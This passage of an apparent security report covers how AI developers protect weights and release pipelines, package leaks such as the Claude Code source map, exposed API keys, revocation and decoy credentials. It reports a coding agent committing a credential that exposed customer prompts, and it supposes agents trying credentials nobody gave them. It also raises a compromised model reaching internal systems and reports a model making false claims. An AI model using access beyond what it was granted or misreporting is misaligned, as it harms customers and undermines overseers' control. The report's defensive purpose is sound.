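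Anthropic excluded attacks by state agencies and sophisticated insiders from this standard. Until that month, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The report lists "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls as something still to reduce but doesn't give their number. One unrecorded exception could connect two domains that are supposed to be separate.

Outside auditors examined an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, and Anthropic holds several general security certificates. This is better evidence than a promise, but it comes mostly from the company's own account, and the report doesn't give the outbound rate or the result of any simulated theft. After the evaluation incidents in July 2026, members of Congress asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep.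 Casar says the company hadn't fully answered.

A developer with a separated design should be able to answer a question close to that one. It may have good reasons not to publish its internal map, and the lack of a public answer doesn't prove that the separation is weak. An outside assessor could check the answer under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether the boundary held.

Anthropic has since started to test much stronger isolation. In an October 2026 update, it said it had built prototypes of its main research systems as they would look under extreme security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes don't have matching physical protection. Anthropic also built a system that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect a swapped or altered model. As part of this, it began signing all text that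 passes between its internal systems, and the signatures have already exposed one harmless fault.

### The cost to research

Separation slows people down, and AI developers compete on speed. A researcher who can't copy a checkpoint to a test machine has to wait for an approval or use a more limited tool. Coding agents also become less useful, as they do when a company limits them to a few repositories. If users report that a model mangles Polish surnames, the cause might be in the app, the serving software or the training data. An agent with access to all three could trace it in an hour, while agents with access to only one each might all report that their part works.

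OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused some jobs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and several weeks later a significant number were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments. Google DeepMind weighs the benefits of each security level against what it calls costs to innovation, and cites this trade-off as a reason for not going beyond Level 2+ for models that could help with cyberattacks.

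In May 2026, Anthropic publicly doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Its prototypes are meant to measure how much isolation reduces productivity. It hasn't published a figure, but one would be more useful than anything now available.

OpenAI's experience shows that strong isolation is hard to add in a hurry to systems that weren't designed for it. It is weaker evidence of how much ongoing work isolation takes when the boundary was there from the start. OpenAI was also mainly separating research from the internet, which affects nearly every experiment that uses online tools. Separating research from the company's own released software should interrupt fewer people, because most experiments don't involve that software.

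A company can estimate that extra work from its own records by counting the changes that affect both training and product code. If it makes 10,000 changes a month, 3% of them affect both and each of those takes an extra hour, the boundary adds 300 hours of work a month, or about two full-time engineers. If 30% affect both, it adds the work of nearly twenty engineers, and the company should probably reorganise its code before it builds the boundary.

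Agents can stay useful in most of the same ways if the company runs a separate one in each domain that can see everything in it. In the Polish surnames case, the product agent could send the training agent a short example that reproduces the fault, once a person or a filter has checked it. This takes longer than a single search, and the example could still hide a malicious instruction. But no agent would have both a copy of the training recipes and the means to publish software.

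Every additional environment also needs its own safeguards, and people can forget to install them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters to block help with biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to models there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer that splits its systems needs to list every route to a model and regularly check what protects each one.

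Competition makes it harder for one company to accept these costs alone. A theft of powerful weights could harm many people outside the company, while the company bears the whole cost of preventing it. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't produce enough security, even though developers have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. Google DeepMind says its recommended levels will do little for society unless the whole field adopts them. This is a good argument for common rules, but it justifies delay less well, since a company whose weights are stolen suffers a large loss whatever its rivals do.

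The easiest boundary to build first is probably the one around publishing. Researchers rarely need to release an app or a package, so giving the release pipeline its own identities, keys and administrators would hardly affect their work. The company could then cut the pipeline's access to the training repository and the checkpoint store, and leave the slower job of isolating the weights from researchers until it has measured how much that would disrupt research.

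## What goes into the released package

A release pipeline with no access to weights or training code can still publish anything in its own build folder. For security purposes, the contents of the released package are everything a recipient can recover from it, including anything the developer did not mean to reveal.

### What travels with the program

Leftovers such as source maps usually get into a package because they were useful to the people who built it. Before publishing a JavaScript program, developers usually run a build tool that joins the source files, removes comments and shortens names, so that `remainingCredit` might become `a`. The result loads faster but is hard to debug, because an error report may point only to character 48,210 of line 1. So the tool can also write a source map, which links each position in the compressed code to a file, line and name in the original. Many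 maps also contain the full text of the original files, and anyone with such a map can restore the source code in seconds, comments included.

Debug symbols do a similar job for programs compiled into machine code. They link addresses in the program to the names of functions and variables, and often to folders on the computer that built it. They don't usually include the source text, but a name such as `check_daily_copy_limit` helps an attacker decide which part of the program to study.

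Feature switches are settings that turn parts of a program on or off. Developers use them to merge unfinished features into the main code without showing them to users. If the program checks a switch when it runs, every user receives the hidden feature's code. The build tool can instead check the switch before release and remove the unused code. A source map can still expose the removed code, because it may contain the whole original file.

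Packages can also contain internal addresses and test data. For example, a developer fixing a bug may save the customer request that caused it as a test case. If the package includes the test folder, the customer's data is released too.

Data left in a container image can end up in other people's software, because developers often build new images on top of existing ones. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of AI apps on public hosting sites, describes an official image from Replicate, a company that hosts AI models. The image contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token appeared in the images of 76 other apps.

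### Websites that publish their own history

Git keeps a repository's whole history in a folder named `.git`. A company can publish this folder by accident if it copies the entire repository to its web server instead of only the site's pages. Most servers don't list a folder's contents, but Git always gives its main files the same names, so a stranger can request them by name, find the identifier of the latest commit and work back through the earlier ones.

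In August 2026 the security company Intruder reported a search for exposed .git folders. It began with 40 million web addresses whose names suggested an app, a test site or an administrator's page. Of the 3.5 million that were active, 28,000 (0.8%) exposed a repository, according to Steer's *We found 28,000 .git repos sitting wide open*. The repositories contained more than 400 AWS keys and 123 OpenAI keys, and many of the credentials Intruder found still worked. Intruder also searched old commits, and Steer says the most damaging leaks were often in deleted files.

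Intruder chose names that were likely to have repositories behind them, so 0.8% isn't the rate for the whole web. Security Affairs' *Nearly 5 Million Web Servers Found Exposing Git Metadata* gives a much larger count from February 2026, with 4.96 million internet addresses exposing the folder and 252,733 exposing working deployment credentials in Git's settings file. One server can use many addresses, which probably explains part of the difference. The remedy is to copy only the finished pages to the server, since visitors don't need the history.

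### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm with a source map inside. The map was 59.8 megabytes, TechSpot (2026) reports, and it let outsiders recover about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the map and posted about it on X the same day.

Accounts differ on where the code was. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) cites a report that the map held the complete text of 1,906 files. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The map was big enough to hold the text, since 512,000 lines of 40 characters come to about 20 megabytes. If the code came from the archive, Anthropic made two mistakes by publishing an internal address and letting strangers download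 from it without a credential.

Anthropic withdrew the version and replaced it with one that had no source map (heise online, *Claude Code unintentionally open source*, 2026). The withdrawal took only hours, but GitHub users had already copied the code more than 41,000 times, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in WeAreDevelopers' *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026). A Python rewrite also appeared.

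Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual deploy step, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, told Nolan that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If the company is right, its normal safeguards had no effective check for a very large debugging file.

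Anthropic also had a warning in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in the same way. The company removed that version from npm. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* describes the 2026 leak as reportedly the third of its kind, and adds that Bun, the software Claude Code runs on, produces source maps unless developers turn them off. Removing a bad release doesn't keep source maps out of the next one if the build tool still produces them.

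### What the leaked code gave away

The leak is a useful test of resilience because outsiders got nearly all the code of a major product at once. Anthropic said the code contained no credentials or customer data. The claim about credentials is more believable than most such claims, because thousands of strangers could search the code and a working key would probably have become known. The leak also exposed no model weights and, as far as outsiders can tell, gave no one access to anything else.

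Competitors learned a good deal from the code, which showed how Claude Code coordinates several agents and controls permissions for about 40 tools. It also contained dozens of switches for unreleased features, including a background mode in which the agent keeps working while the user is away. One feature, "Undercover Mode", instructed the model not to reveal internal information when it contributed to public projects.

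The leak exposed comments that compression had removed from earlier packages, and some of the most revealing material was in them. TechSpot reports one comment saying that the latest version of a model code-named Capybara made false claims at a rate in the high 20s per cent, worse than earlier versions. Some developers thought the damage was exaggerated, because anyone could already read the compressed code and the prompts in earlier packages. Outsiders had reverse-engineered Claude Code before, and Axios notes that Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice.

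The design therefore worked well to limit further access, but was less effective at limiting what competitors could learn. Anthropic could have revealed less to competitors by keeping test results and model names out of the product's code, including its comments. The exposure of the permission checks should matter less, because hiding them was never a sound defence, though attackers can now look for flaws in them more quickly.

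Days earlier, Anthropic had exposed a different set of files through the content system behind its website. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that outsiders could access nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including details of a private event for chief executives and a draft post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Locks Down Unpublished Files After CMS Error Exposes Drafts*, the system made files public unless someone set them to private. Anthropic restricted access after Fortune contacted it.

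The leak from the content system was easier to close than the leak from the package, which was already on users' machines. A copy of the draft post still survives in an online archive, however. The content system made files public by default, which is a weakness even if staff are careful. If they upload 3,000 confidential files and remember to hide each one 99.9% of the time, the chance of exposing at least one is about 95%. With a private default, the same rate of forgetfulness would leave a few finished posts invisible, and their writers would soon notice.

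### Lists of what to leave out and what to include

Developers make the same choice of default when deciding which files go into a package. With an exclude list, they publish everything except the files named, while with an include list, like the manifest for moving model weights, they publish only the files named.

Suppose a small tool has its program in `dist/cli.js`, some keys in `.env` and customer data in `tests/`. An exclude list that names `.env` and `tests/` keeps the keys and data out of the package while including the program. So does an include list that names either the `dist/` folder or the one file in it. Then a coding agent saves a settings file, the build tool starts writing a source map, and an engineer adds `parser.wasm`, a component the program needs.

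| New file | Should users get it? | Exclude list | Include list naming the folder `dist/` | Include list naming `dist/cli.js` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | No | Published | Left out | Left out |
| `dist/cli.js.map` | No | Published | Published | Left out |
| `dist/parser.wasm` | Yes | Published | Published | Left out, so the tool breaks |

Both mistakes possible with an exclude list are easy to miss because the tool still works. The strictest include list allows only one kind of mistake, and the first test of the finished package reveals it. A less strict include list names a whole folder, which keeps out stray files from the rest of the project but not files that the build tool writes into that folder. Many projects use this form because it needs less upkeep.

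Lakera found the agent's settings file in 428 npm packages. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that npm has no built-in rule against publishing the file, and that developers who knew to exclude `.env` had no reason to think of a file that didn't exist when they wrote their exclusion lists. Projects that instead list the files to include generally leave it out.

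Lakera recommends adding the settings folder to `.npmignore`, npm's exclude list. This can expose keys in a project that doesn't yet have that file. Without `.npmignore`, npm excludes the files listed in `.gitignore`, which often include `.env`. Once a developer creates `.npmignore`, npm stops using `.gitignore` in that folder, so a new file that lists only the agent's settings can let the keys in `.env` into the package. Using an include list instead avoids this problem.

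### Checking the finished package

An include list controls which files go into the package, but not what those files contain. For example, if the source code reads a key from `process.env.MODEL_KEY`, a build tool may write the actual key into `dist/cli.js`, which is on the list.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched for such keys on about 10 million websites as a browser would load them. They found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles made by a build tool. The researchers conclude that scanning source code would miss these, but they didn't have the sites' source code to compare, so some of the keys may have been in it too.

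The credentials included 119 GitHub tokens, which together gave access to 9,720 repositories, more than 4,000 of them private. One token alone gave access to 3,496 repositories. Twenty tokens could be used to publish packages, so a token left in one company's web page could have let a stranger alter software that other companies install.

The pipeline should inspect the exact file it will upload. The command `npm pack --dry-run` lists what a package would contain, but publishing can trigger extra build steps that the dry run skips. It is safer to create the package once, unpack it for checking, and upload the same file unchanged. The check can search for credentials, internal addresses and source maps, and compare the list of files with the previous release. If a new type of file appears or the package grows by more than, say, 20%, the pipeline can stop until a person approves the change.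 Either test would probably have flagged a 59.8-megabyte source map.

Building on a clean machine also helps. The pipeline starts a fresh machine, copies one commit from the repository onto it, builds the package and deletes the machine. An engineer's private settings can't get into the package unless somebody has committed them. A clean machine wouldn't have prevented the Claude Code leak if the build produced the source map, because any machine with the same settings would have produced it.

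Even a clean package may fetch other people's code during installation. On the day of the Claude Code leak, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library that Claude Code used. InfoQ reports that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC may have received malware that gave the attackers remote access. The two events were unrelated, and inspecting Anthropic's files wouldn't have revealed the malware. Anthropic has since encouraged users to switch to a standalone installer that doesn't fetch libraries from npm.

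### What a signed record of origin proves

A build service can attach a signed record, called provenance, to each package. The record lists the repository, commit and workflow that produced the package, along with the package's hash. The main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its Build Level 3 requires the service to stop builds from influencing each other and to prevent build steps from accessing the signing key.

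To use the record, an installer calculates the package's hash, compares it with the signed hash and checks that the repository is the expected one. This detects an altered package that an attacker uploads from their own computer with a stolen publishing token, provided the installer requires a record.

The record doesn't prove that the package is safe or that the developer meant to publish everything in it. A valid record for Claude Code 2.1.88 would have confirmed the package's origin even though the package contained a source map. A record also doesn't prove that the code in the repository is free of malicious changes, since if an attacker gets one merged, the package built from that code will still receive a correct record.

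The TanStack attack in May 2026 exposed another gap. The malicious packages had valid Level 3 records, according to Kurmi (2026) of the security company StepSecurity. SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers' code reached the release workflow through a cache shared with jobs that tested outsiders' changes, so the records correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow. SLSA's Level 3 rules forbid one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, so the workflow arguably didn't qualify for the Level 3 label on its packages.

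A developer can reduce this risk by giving release builds their own cache, or none. It can also build the same commit on a second, independent machine and compare the hashes. The planted code would have made the two packages differ. The comparison works only if the build gives identical output every time. Many builds don't, because they include the date or list files in a varying order.

### Why an app cannot keep a key

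None of these checks can protect a key that the program needs in order to work. If an app contacts a model service directly, it has to send a key that the service accepts, so a usable key must exist on the user's device, even if the app stores it encrypted. The user can install a certificate that lets them read the app's traffic, as developers routinely do when testing their own software.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, used this method on 444 free iPhone apps with AI features. They asked each app a test question, recorded its request and sent a similar one from a computer. They got a valid AI response through 282 apps, or 64%:

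- 54 apps sent the AI company's own key in readable form.
- 92 used a server belonging to the app's developer, which kept the key but answered anyone, with no login or token.
- 136 used a developer's server that required a token, and the token also worked outside the app.

The headline figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers recorded each token on their own phones, and a server normally accepts a user's valid token wherever it comes from. The danger depends on how much the token allows and for how long. The other 146 apps, about a third of the sample, are much clearer failures.

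Apps that sent the key directly often revealed their system prompts too, because a request to the AI company's service must include both. This happened in 28 of the 54 apps. Some apps also leak access to other services. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes an AI companion app whose code contained both an OpenAI token and a private key for Google's cloud.

Developers can make the traffic harder to read. In the iPhone study, 143 apps resisted interception in some way, and the researchers got past the defences of 58. They succeeded against 55% of the apps with one defence but only 7% of those that combined several. These figures are for one research tool, and an attacker who wants a particular app's key can spend much longer on that app. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025), a study of Android apps, found 25 that encrypted or signed their requests.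 The researchers got around this in 11 of them by making the app produce valid requests on their behalf.

### Moving the key to a server

The alternative is for the developer to keep the key on a server and give each user a limited token. A request then works like this:

1. The user logs in, and the server issues a token that identifies them, expires in an hour and allows 50 questions a day.
2. The app sends the token and the user's question to the server.
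3. The server checks the token and the number of questions already asked. It rejects the request if the question is too long.
4. The server adds the system prompt, chooses the model and sends the request to the AI company with the real key.
5. The server returns only the answer to the app.

If each question costs the developer one cent, a stolen token can cost at most 50 cents a day. An attacker could still create 10,000 free accounts and cost the developer $5,000 a day, so the server also has to limit new accounts and total spending. Ibrahim and colleagues found servers that gave guests a fresh token whenever they asked, which made the limit on each token almost useless.

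The server has to enforce the limits itself. Of the 181 Android apps in the manual part of that study, 68 tried to limit the length of a question. The researchers got around the limit in 63, because only the app's text box enforced it. They failed with the other five, whose servers checked the length. They bypassed at least one restriction in 127 of the 181 apps.

Moving the key to a server without adding a login creates the problem that Gao and colleagues found in 92 iPhone apps. An outsider can't steal the key but can still use the model through the server at the developer's expense. This can be harder to fix than an exposed key, because a developer can cancel a key in minutes, while adding a login may require changes to both the server and the app. Ninety days after the researchers warned the developers, 31 of the 92 open servers still worked for strangers, compared with at most five of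 the 54 exposed keys.

Thirty of the 136 recorded tokens still worked after 90 days. Some had no expiry date, one was valid for 100 years, and some servers accepted tokens that had already expired. In total, 66 of the 282 apps (23%) were still open to misuse. The paper's abstract gives 72%, but that figure includes apps whose servers had shut down, returned errors or limited further requests.

### Old packages and new permissions

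Fixing the next version of an app doesn't change the copies people already have. A study of 10,331 Android and iPhone apps found that developers often removed a secret from later versions but forgot to revoke it, according to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025* (2025).

A key that is harmless when published can become dangerous later. For years Google told developers that they could safely put certain API keys in web pages, because the keys mainly identified a project for services such as Google Maps. Google later let the same type of key access its Gemini models. If someone turned on Gemini in a project, an unrestricted Maps key from that project began to work for Gemini too, without any warning to its owner. A stranger could then copy the key from the web page, run up charges and possibly read files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

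Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of web pages from November 2025. One belonged to Google and had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Google first said the behaviour was intended, then accepted it as a flaw after seeing examples from its own sites.

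Developers who checked these pages at publication would have found nothing wrong. They would have had to check again whenever Google changed what the keys could do, which few would think of. Separate keys for public and private uses are a better solution, and Google has moved towards them. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys of the old type on 19 June 2026, and that Google planned to stop accepting all keys of the old type by September. The new keys work only with Gemini by default. Some developers had already received large bills, including one who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key's theft.

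## Revoking keys, planting decoys and living with what cannot be recalled

A developer with an $82,000 bill from a stolen key can stop the charges only through the service that issued the key, because the thief's copy still works after the developer removes the key from the web page.

### Revocation, rotation and deletion

Revoking a credential means making the issuing service refuse it. The service usually keeps a record of valid keys and checks each request against it. Once somebody cancels a key's entry, every copy of the key stops working, including copies the owner doesn't know about. Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one, but the old one keeps working until somebody disables it. Deleting a copy of a key doesn't change the service's records, so any other copies still work.

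Some tokens are harder to revoke because the service doesn't look them up. It checks the signature and expiry date in the token and accepts any token that passes. To cancel one early, the service has to keep a list of tokens to refuse, or change the signing key, which cancels every other token signed with it. Microsoft's storage link with the 2051 expiry date contained a token of this sort.

### The order of work

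Suppose an engineer finds a storage key in a public repository at noon, in a commit from 9 a.m. The team should then work in this order:

1. Revoke the key. Some services, including AWS, let the owner deactivate a key and switch it back on later, which makes a mistaken revocation cheap to undo.
2. Issue a replacement, with fewer permissions if possible, and give it to the programs that need it.
3. Read the access logs from 9 a.m., when the key became public, rather than from noon.
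4. Look for accounts, keys or scheduled jobs that an intruder created, and remove them.
5. Clean the key out of the repository's history.

Revoking a leaked key before issuing its replacement can be worth the outage, though many teams would rather issue the replacement first so that nothing breaks. Suppose the replacement takes two hours and the service loses $5,000 for each hour it is down. Revoking first costs $10,000. If waiting carries a 5% chance that a stranger does $1 million of damage in those two hours, it costs $50,000 on average. Strangers have tried keys posted on GitHub within minutes, so 5% isn't overly pessimistic. If the key can only read a public dataset, the team can reasonably issue the replacement first.

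By default, AWS's audit log records changes to storage settings but not reads of individual files. Unless the team had turned on logging for file reads, an empty log doesn't show that nobody copied anything.

The fourth step matters because an intruder with a working key often tries to get another way in. In 2026 attackers stole decoy AWS keys from AI services and used them to list storage folders and search the two AWS services that store secrets for programs. They then tried to create new user accounts and new keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. The decoys opened only empty accounts. In a real account, any users they created would have kept their access after the owner revoked the original key. The team would also have had to revoke any secrets the attackers had found, starting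 again at the first step for each one.

Cleaning the history comes last because it is slow and doesn't affect copies that strangers already have. A team that starts there delays more urgent work and may lose the record of when the key first appeared, which it needs to interpret the logs.

### Why leaked keys go on working

Over 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Owners who hadn't acted early were evidently not catching up. About 9% of the secrets still working at the start of 2025 stopped working that year, compared with an average of roughly 11 to 16% a year before then, depending on when in 2022 the company first tested them.

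The set excludes keys that their owners cancelled before GitGuardian could confirm they worked, so the share of all leaked keys that still work after four years must be lower than 64%. But the figure shows how rarely owners go back and cancel a key they missed or ignored at first.

Often nobody knows who owns a leaked key. GitGuardian says security teams need to know which machine identities exist, who owns them and what they can access. Suppose a leaked key belonged to an engineer who left in 2023, and the logs show 30 requests a day from somewhere in the company's network. The requests might come from an abandoned test or from the billing system. Whoever revokes the key will be blamed if billing stops, but nobody in particular will be blamed if a thief uses it next month, so people in that position tend to ask for more time.

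An inventory removes much of the uncertainty. For each key, it should list the issuer, the programs that use it, its permissions, when it was last used and which team owns it. The owner should be a team rather than a person because people leave. The company should build the list from the issuers' records as well as its own code, since people won't think to list keys they have forgotten. If a key still has no owner, an engineer can run a "scream test" by deactivating it briefly during working hours to see what fails.

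Giving each program its own key limits what a revocation breaks. If 40 programs share one key and each takes 15 minutes to update, replacing that key takes ten hours of work. If each program has its own, replacing a key means updating one program, which takes 15 minutes. But the company then has 40 keys to look after, which is hardly practical without a secrets manager.

Rehearsing key revocation helps a company find programs missing from its inventory, such as a forgotten billing script, before a leak. Each month, the company can create a new key, switch its programs over, wait until the logs show no more use of the old key and then disable it. In an emergency, it skips the wait. Regular practice also shows how long revocation takes, which matters because an attacker can use a leaked key with no expiry date until it is revoked.

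### When the issuer cancels the key

Under GitHub's partner scheme, a service that issues keys can register the pattern its keys follow and an address for reports. GitHub scans public code, and when text matches the pattern, it sends the key and its location to the issuer. GitHub signs the report so the issuer can verify that it came from GitHub. The issuer confirms that the key is real, then decides whether to revoke it, restrict it or only notify the owner.

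There is little evidence on how well this works. PyPI automatically revokes its tokens once they are reported. In the Codatus experiment, AWS took hours to restrict the planted keys. That was far too slow to stop the first visitors, but much faster than the key owners in GitGuardian's data acted. A restricted key can still pass a simple validity test, so counts of valid leaked keys probably overstate the danger somewhat.

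An issuer has good reason to hesitate before cancelling a leaked key, because it can't see what depends on it. Cancelling a key that runs a hospital's booking system could do more harm than the leak. Anyone with a copy of a key could also get it cancelled by posting it on GitHub, whether out of malice or as a crude way to help its owner. PyPI takes less risk when it cancels an upload token, because the owner can't publish only until they make another one.

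Automatic revocation also works only if the key has a recognisable format, the issuer takes part and the leak is somewhere that GitHub scans. A database password in a private chat meets none of these conditions.

### How a decoy works

A company can revoke a key only after it learns of the leak. A decoy credential, also called a canary or honeytoken, helps it find out sooner. The decoy looks like an ordinary key but gives access to nothing of value. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. It is usually a real AWS key for an empty account with full logging.

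Nobody will guess a decoy key, because the secret part of an AWS key has 40 characters, each with 64 possible values, which makes 2²⁴⁰ combinations. Anyone who logs in with the decoy must have got it from a copy. The owner can tell which copy by planting a different decoy in each place, such as the training repository, the build logs and the staff wiki.

An intruder can still use the real keys stored beside a decoy. If they find r real keys and d decoys and try them in random order, they will try an average of r/(d + 1) real keys before the first decoy. With nine real keys, that is 4.5 if there is one decoy and 1.5 if there are five. An automated attacker may test the whole set within minutes, so the main benefit of decoys is that the company learns of the theft that day rather than months later.

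The company's own tools can set off its decoy keys. A scanner that verifies keys will log in with any decoy it finds, and a coding agent looking for a way to finish a task may do the same. Security staff can configure the scanner to skip the decoys, but they must then keep the list of decoys secret, because an intruder who reads it will know which keys to avoid. An alarm caused by an agent is still worth investigating, because the agent tried credentials that nobody had given it.

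Decoys can also protect files that contain no keys. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to models and argues that companies need to detect theft as well as prevent it. Some older model formats can run code when somebody loads the file. A company could store a worthless model in one of these formats next to its real ones and have it contact a company server when loaded. A careful thief would load it on a machine with no internet connection, so the company would receive no alert.

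### Two million prompts with decoys

Decoys can also test what happens to data inside other companies. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, used them to check AI services between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the company's own account of the study, reports that he seeded two million prompts with decoys and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and privacy settings that had been ignored.

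Many requests for AI models pass through one or more routers, companies that forward each request to whichever provider runs the model. Moore's team put a different fake secret in each prompt and sent the prompt once, to one provider. The secrets included AWS keys, passwords for remote login, web addresses and references to private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use the secrets, and could match each attempt to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting involved.

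To map the routes, the team included in each request the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests, which exposed the chain because each router wrapped an error message around the one from the next system. KBY Technologies reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes and that several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

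The largest theft involved about 200 AWS keys, which the team had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attackers took every request from those periods and tested some of the keys within hours. Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers had a "zero data retention" setting, which means the provider doesn't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. None of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

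Other secrets leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request, some sellers recorded the prompts and tried the secrets they found. Someone on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and entered them by hand. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes the path from leaked secret to attack as fully automated, which fits the AWS keys but not the passwords entered by hand.

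Outsiders can't check much of this, because Dragos hasn't named the three providers or said how many it tested. Without that number, nobody can work out what share of AI providers had intruders. Some companies have confirmed parts of it, however. On 22 November the router OpenRouter announced that, after its own investigations, it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (providers' entry points for particular models). According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), some of the endpoints lost the status only as a precaution, so not all 125 were found to have broken their zero-retention promises. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers as of 1 December, and they may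 not be the same three that Dragos found.

### What an alarm proves

When somebody uses a decoy key, its owner knows that a person or program has read the text containing it and extracted the key, but not yet where in the chain that happened. Some of the keys stolen in October came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests at the provider's entry point. That is plausible, but an attacker who stole a log of incoming requests could have obtained the same keys, because the log would also include rejected requests.

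The alarm is also weak evidence of who the visitor was. A program can connect under any name, and its address may belong to a rented server. Moore's team could still link two of the breaches because one server used secrets from both providers together, almost as soon as the team had sent them.

A visit to a decoy web address is weaker evidence than the use of a key, because security software opens links routinely. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, gave this explanation after OpenRouter's announcement, saying that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, and had automatically opened some of those addresses. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that MiniMax has turned this off on the routes it confirmed and deleted the addresses from its logs. In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers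 had reached outsiders, apart from the visits to the addresses.

Moore's team recorded one visit, involving an unnamed Chinese AI lab, that is much harder to explain by automatic monitoring. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had held back all but the first eight characters of the link from the provider, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the rest.

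The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen. An intruder may take source code or personal data without ever trying a key, or may recognise the decoys. They may also wait before trying a stolen key, so an alarm shows only the latest date the theft could have happened.

### Together AI's stored prompts

On 21 November 2026, two days after Moore's study appeared, Together AI disclosed the leak in which a coding agent had exposed customers' prompts. According to the company's *Security event*, the leak affected some of the prompts that customers sent in June and July to its serverless service, which runs models on request.

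The samples came from requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July. The company says it had authorisation to use them for testing. The agent was working on a public project called xorl when it committed the credential for the private repository that held the samples. Faisal reports that Together AI's automatic scanning found the credential and somebody reversed the commit, but only after the outsider had downloaded the samples.

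Only revoking the credential closes the private repository, because reversing the commit deletes the credential without disabling it. Faisal's account omits how long after the commit the scanner raised its alert and when the company revoked the credential, so outsiders can't tell which delay let the intruder in.

Five of the credentials that the intruder found in the samples and tested were Dragos decoys. A scanner can detect that a credential is public, but the decoys also showed what somebody did with the files behind it. A decoy's alarm can still mislead investigators about where the leak occurred. Moore's team had put its secrets into ordinary requests to a model, so anyone who knew only that would have looked for an intruder in the machines that answer requests. The intruder had taken these five from a set of test data on another company's site.

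Together AI hasn't said whether the intruder also found real credentials, because its review of the samples was still under way. Only the customers could have revoked them, since other companies had issued them, and a customer who pasted a key into a prompt on 14 July had to wait 130 days for the public notice. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised its users sooner, telling those who had used three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as leaked and to revoke any exposed keys. That advice is sound even if MiniMax's explanation is correct, because customers have no way to check the explanation.

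Together AI has hired forensic investigators and is working with the police. It now uses short-lived or narrower credentials, or none where a service allows that, and checks every pull request for credentials. It has also changed its rules for coding agents and made zero retention the default for new accounts, though existing customers still have to turn it on themselves. The narrower credentials and the new default probably matter most, since the samples got out even though the scanner had worked.

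The company says it has no reason to believe that the intruder passed the samples on, and understands that they have since been deleted. Nobody can verify that no copies remain, because deleting a file does not affect copies of it, and an intruder who wants to avoid prosecution has a strong reason to say that none exist.

### Code, weights and ideas

Anthropic used takedown requests to try to limit the spread of Claude Code's source code. Under US copyright law, an owner can send a hosting site a notice listing infringing copies, and the site normally removes them to protect itself from liability. Someone whose copy is removed can object, and the site may then restore it after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner goes to court.

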